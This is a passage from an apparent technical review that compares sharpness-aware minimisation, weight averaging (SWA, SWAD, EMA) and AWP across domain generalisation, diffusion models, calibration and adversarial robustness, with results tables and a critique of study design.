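Limited tuning also makes the main results less certain. Kaddour and colleagues tuned only the settings specific to each method, because a full search for every method on every task would have taken too many runs. They took the other settings, such as the learning rate, mostly from earlier work. For the two convolutional networks, most of these settings came from the original SAM paper, which may favour SAM. The researchers also gave all methods the same number of epochs, so SAM used about twice the computation of SWA.

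### Images unlike the training data

Flatness could matter more when the test images come from a different source, because the test loss then differs more from the training loss. In domain generalisation, a classifier trains on several kinds of images, such as photographs, cartoons and paintings, and the test uses another kind, such as sketches. Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, developed a version of SWA for this problem. Networks overfit within a few epochs on these small datasets, so SWA would average too few weights and include some from after overfitting had begun. SWAD makes two changes:

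1. It adds the weights to the average after every training step instead of once every epoch or so.
2. It starts averaging when the loss on held-out images stops falling and ends when that loss has stayed well above its earlier level, usually by 30%.

Cha and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on five datasets, holding out each kind of image in turn. The table gives accuracy on the unseen kind:

| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
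|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, published | 85.5% | 77.5% | 66.5% | 46.1% | 40.9% | 63.3% |
| Ordinary training, rerun | 84.2% | 77.3% | 67.6% | 47.8% | 44.0% | 64.2% |
| SAM | 85.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% | 43.3% | 44.3% | 64.5% |
| SWA | 86.9% | 76.6% | 69.3% | 49.2% | 45.9% | 65.6% |
| SWAD | 88.1% | 79.1% | 70.6% | 50.0% | 46.5% | 66.9% |
| SAM with SWAD | 87.1% | 78.5% | 69.9% | 45.3% | 46.5% | 65.5% |

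The paper reports that SWAD beats the published baseline by 3.6 points. The gain falls to 2.7 points against a rerun of the baseline, which is the fairer comparison because the rerun trained three times as long on DomainNet. SAM's gain falls from 1.2 points to 0.3 against the same rerun.

Most of SWAD's advantage comes from choosing when to start and stop averaging. On PACS and VLCS, averaging at every step over a fixed period gave 81.7%, barely better than SWA's 81.6%. Choosing the start and end by the held-out loss but averaging only every 100 steps gave 82.2%, and choosing them this way while averaging at every step gave 83.0%.

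Adding SAM to SWAD lowered average accuracy by 1.4 points. Cha and colleagues suspect that SAM makes successive weights too similar for averaging to help much. But they did not tune SAM for the combination, and two thirds of the drop comes from TerraIncognita, where SAM did badly on its own. Kaddour and colleagues found that averaging usually improved SAM.

The two studies also differ on which method finds flatter weights. Cha and colleagues found SWA flatter than SAM on PACS, and SWAD flatter than both. They measured the average rise in loss in random directions, whereas Kaddour and colleagues measured the steepest curvature, which SAM targets more directly. The tasks were also different, so the results do not necessarily conflict.

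The theory behind SWAD offers little support for it. It bounds the error on the unseen kind of image by the highest training loss within a radius $\gamma$, plus the difference between the kinds of images, plus a statistical term. With $k$ weights, $m$ training images and a region of weight space of diameter $D$, that last term is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ln(D/\gamma)}{m}}.$$

A ResNet-50 has about 23 million weights and PACS has about 10,000 images. Even if the region were only ten times as wide as the radius, the term would exceed 70, while the loss cannot exceed 1.

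### Diffusion models

*Understanding Flatness in Generative Models* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2025) compared SAM, SWA and EMA on diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing some of it at each step. The study measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), the difference between the statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better. Its datasets included LSUN Tower, which contains photographs of towers, and FFHQ, which contains photographs of faces.

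| Dataset and number of steps | Ordinary training | EMA | SWA | SAM | SAM and EMA | SAM and SWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20 steps | 34.47 | 10.63 | 11.00 | 9.01 | 7.00 | 7.27 |
| CIFAR-10, 100 steps | 8.80 | 4.06 | 3.78 | 3.83 | 3.18 | 2.96 |
| LSUN Tower, 20 steps | 36.65 | 7.87 | 8.72 | 16.02 | 6.66 | 6.50 |
| LSUN Tower, 100 steps | 8.57 | 2.49 | 2.31 | 4.79 | 2.30 | 2.27 |
| FFHQ, 20 steps | 30.81 | 19.03 | 17.93 | 31.89 | 21.48 | 21.11 |
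| FFHQ, 100 steps | 7.53 | 6.19 | 5.49 | 12.43 | 6.44 | 5.32 |

Averaging improved image quality in every case. SAM helped about as much on CIFAR-10 and less on LSUN Tower. It made the images worse on FFHQ, although the paper describes flat minima as a consistent benefit. Combining SAM with averaging gave the best results on CIFAR-10 and LSUN Tower. On FFHQ, the combination beat averaging alone in only one case, by 0.17.

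On CIFAR-10, EMA improved the images without flattening the loss, cutting the 20-step FID by more than two thirds. The average loss under random weight noise was 0.097 after ordinary training, 0.099 with either kind of averaging and 0.063 with SAM. Noise cancellation can explain EMA's improvement.

Flatter models lost much less quality after quantisation. Lee and colleagues rounded the weights of the CIFAR-10 models to 8 bits without further training. With 20 steps, the FID rose from 10.63 to 20.65 for EMA, but it stayed at about 9 for SAM and rose only from 7.00 to 7.20 for the two combined. This agrees with what Watts and colleagues found for language models pretrained with SAM.

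SAM also reduced exposure bias on CIFAR-10. During training, a diffusion model receives real images with added noise, but during generation it receives its own imperfect output, so its errors can build up. The squared size of the predicted noise differed between training and generation by 11.39 with ordinary training and by 3.32 with SAM. The networks trained for the same number of steps, so SAM again used about twice the computation.

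### Conflicting results on the same network

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SURE*, combined SAM and SWA with other techniques to make a classifier's confidence more reliable. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 reached 75.87% accuracy with ordinary training, 76.60% with SAM, 77.65% with SWA and 77.82% with both. The complete SURE method, which adds a form of mixup, a loss that ranks examples by how often the network gets them right, and a different last layer, reached 80.49%. Adding SAM to SWA raised accuracy by only 0.17 points, while the other techniques together added 2.67 points, more than either SAM or SWA added to ordinary training.

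Li and colleagues also tested how well confidence separates right from wrong predictions. They ranked the test images by confidence, computed the error rate among the most confident ones, and averaged this rate over all possible cut-offs. The average was 6.9% for ordinary training, 6.3% for SAM, 5.6% for SWA and 5.5% for SAM and SWA combined. The methods ranked in the same order on accuracy.

Kaddour and colleagues had found SAM slightly ahead of SWA on CIFAR-100. Ratchatorn and Tanaka found it far ahead of plain averaging with a WideResNet, but behind with a ResNet-50. The table compares the three studies on WideResNets with 28 layers:

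| Study | Ordinary training | SAM | Averaging | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues | 80.93% | 82.75% | 82.55% | 83.17% |
| Li and colleagues (SURE) | 79.15% | 80.67% | 81.31% | 81.66% |
| Ratchatorn and Tanaka | 81.50% | 84.05% | 81.96% | – |

Accuracy is lower in the SURE experiments partly because a tenth of the training images were held out. Across the three studies, SAM raised accuracy by 1.5 to 2.6 points and weight averaging raised it by 0.5 to 2.2, so which method does better depends heavily on how each team set up averaging.

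The learning rate alone does not explain the disagreement. The SURE experiments kept it at 0.05 while averaging, whereas Kaddour and colleagues let it fall as usual. But when Kaddour and colleagues tried a constant rate of 0.05 with a ResNet-18, SWA's accuracy dropped by 0.66 points.

The studies agree more closely on transformers. In the SURE experiments, SAM raised the accuracy of a pre-trained vision transformer on CIFAR-100 from 89.71% to 90.43%, and SWA raised it to 90.17%. SAM also outperformed SWA on the transformers that Kaddour and colleagues tested.

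### AWP and averaging in adversarial training

*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) compared AWP with weight averaging and many other changes to adversarial training, including TRADES, MART, extra unlabelled images, stronger augmentation, penalties on large weights and different activation functions. The models were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs with seven-step PGD at 8/255.

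They measured the flatness of the robust loss in two ways, rerunning the attack on the images at the changed weights:

- Average-case sharpness is the mean rise in robust loss over ten random weight changes, each up to half the size of the layer it affects.
- Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise that a joint attack on images and weights can find, with changes of at most 0.075% of each layer's size.

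Both measures scale the weight perturbation to each layer, so rescaling whole layers does not affect them. Rescaling did affect the largest Hessian eigenvalue of one trained network, changing it from 1,990 to 505 or 7,936 while the network's robustness stayed the same.

Across all the networks, robust test loss correlated more strongly with average-case sharpness (0.85) than with worst-case sharpness (0.54), although AWP is designed to reduce the worst case. Stutz and colleagues caution that the worst-case measure is more sensitive to the permitted size of the change to the weights, which makes it harder to compare between methods.

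The correlation is weaker evidence about robust accuracy. Late in training, the robust test loss reached about 4 because the networks were confidently wrong. Giving all ten classes equal probability would result in a loss of only 2.3. At that level, a lower loss mostly means less confidence in wrong answers. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards less extreme probabilities, nearly halved average-case sharpness but raised robust accuracy by only 1.6 points. The sharpness measures correct for the size of the weights but not for the size of the scores, so part of the correlation probably reflects confidence.

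The table converts robust errors under AutoAttack to accuracies. The sharpness values are for the end of training.

| Training | Robust accuracy at the end | With early stopping | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 37.2% | 45.4% | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| Weight averaging | 40.0% | 47.0% | 1.28 | 5.98 |
| AWP | 45.7% | 46.4% | 0.35 | 2.68 |
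| TRADES | 43.3% | 46.6% | 0.57 | 2.25 |
| AutoAugment | 46.0% | 46.5% | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Entropy-SGD | 41.4% | 43.1% | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 51.1% | 51.1% | 0.32 | 1.20 |

At the end of training, AWP had 5.7 points higher robust accuracy than averaging, because it largely prevented robust overfitting and averaging did not. With early stopping, averaging was 0.6 points higher. The test used 1,000 images, so this difference amounts to six images and could easily be due to chance.

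Averaging did not make the final network flatter on the average-case measure. The averaged weights came from a run that was already overfitting, which matches what Rebuffi and colleagues saw with an EMA. AWP flattened the loss on both the average-case and worst-case measures, but AutoAugment reached much lower worst-case sharpness without perturbing any weights.

The network trained with Entropy-SGD, which explicitly searches for wide valleys in the loss, had the lowest average-case sharpness in the table but was not the most robust. It also had the lowest accuracy with early stopping. Stutz and colleagues also tested published networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. These were flatter and more robust than the networks they trained themselves, but they used other architectures and early stopping, so flatness was only one of several differences.

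Additional data mattered more than the choice between AWP and averaging. With extra unlabelled images, early stopping made no difference, and robust accuracy was 4.1 points higher than the table's best early-stopped result without them. AWP had also added little to training with extra images in its original experiments.

### Choosing a method at equal computation

These comparisons ran averaging and SAM for the same number of epochs or steps, so where averaging did better, it also used about half the computation. This makes averaging the clear first choice for graph networks and for images unlike the training data. For such images, when averaging starts and stops matters as much as averaging itself, and SWAD's rule for choosing those points needs only a held-out set.

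For convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, whether longer training would let SWA match SAM depends on the study. Izmailov and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 with SWA for 50% longer and gained 0.7 points of accuracy. A gain of that size would cancel SAM's 0.2-point lead in Kaddour and colleagues' results, but not its 2.1-point lead in Ratchatorn and Tanaka's. It therefore makes sense to add averaging first, since it takes little extra computation, and then check whether SAM improves on it.

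Combining SAM with averaging could take little more computation than averaging alone if SAM were used only at the end of training. Kaddour and colleagues averaged only the last tenth of the SAM run for their WideResNet, and Zhou and colleagues needed SAM for only a few final epochs. Training normally and then using SAM with averaging for the last tenth would add about 10% to the computation, but neither study tested this schedule.

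SAM has the better record in fine-tuning language models, where it beat SWA on all ten tasks. Most of the gains over ordinary fine-tuning were below one point, and no study here gave the ordinary method twice the computation. But fine-tuning runs are usually short, so doubling their computation may be acceptable. SAM also makes sense for a model that someone will later quantise or fine-tune further. Unlike EMA, it protected diffusion models from quantisation.

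In adversarial training, AWP and averaging both add little computation, so it hardly affects the choice between them. AWP is safer if training has to run to the end without measuring robustness on held-out data. With early stopping, the results of Stutz and colleagues give no reason to prefer either method. They tested the two only separately, so whether combining them would add their gains together is unknown.
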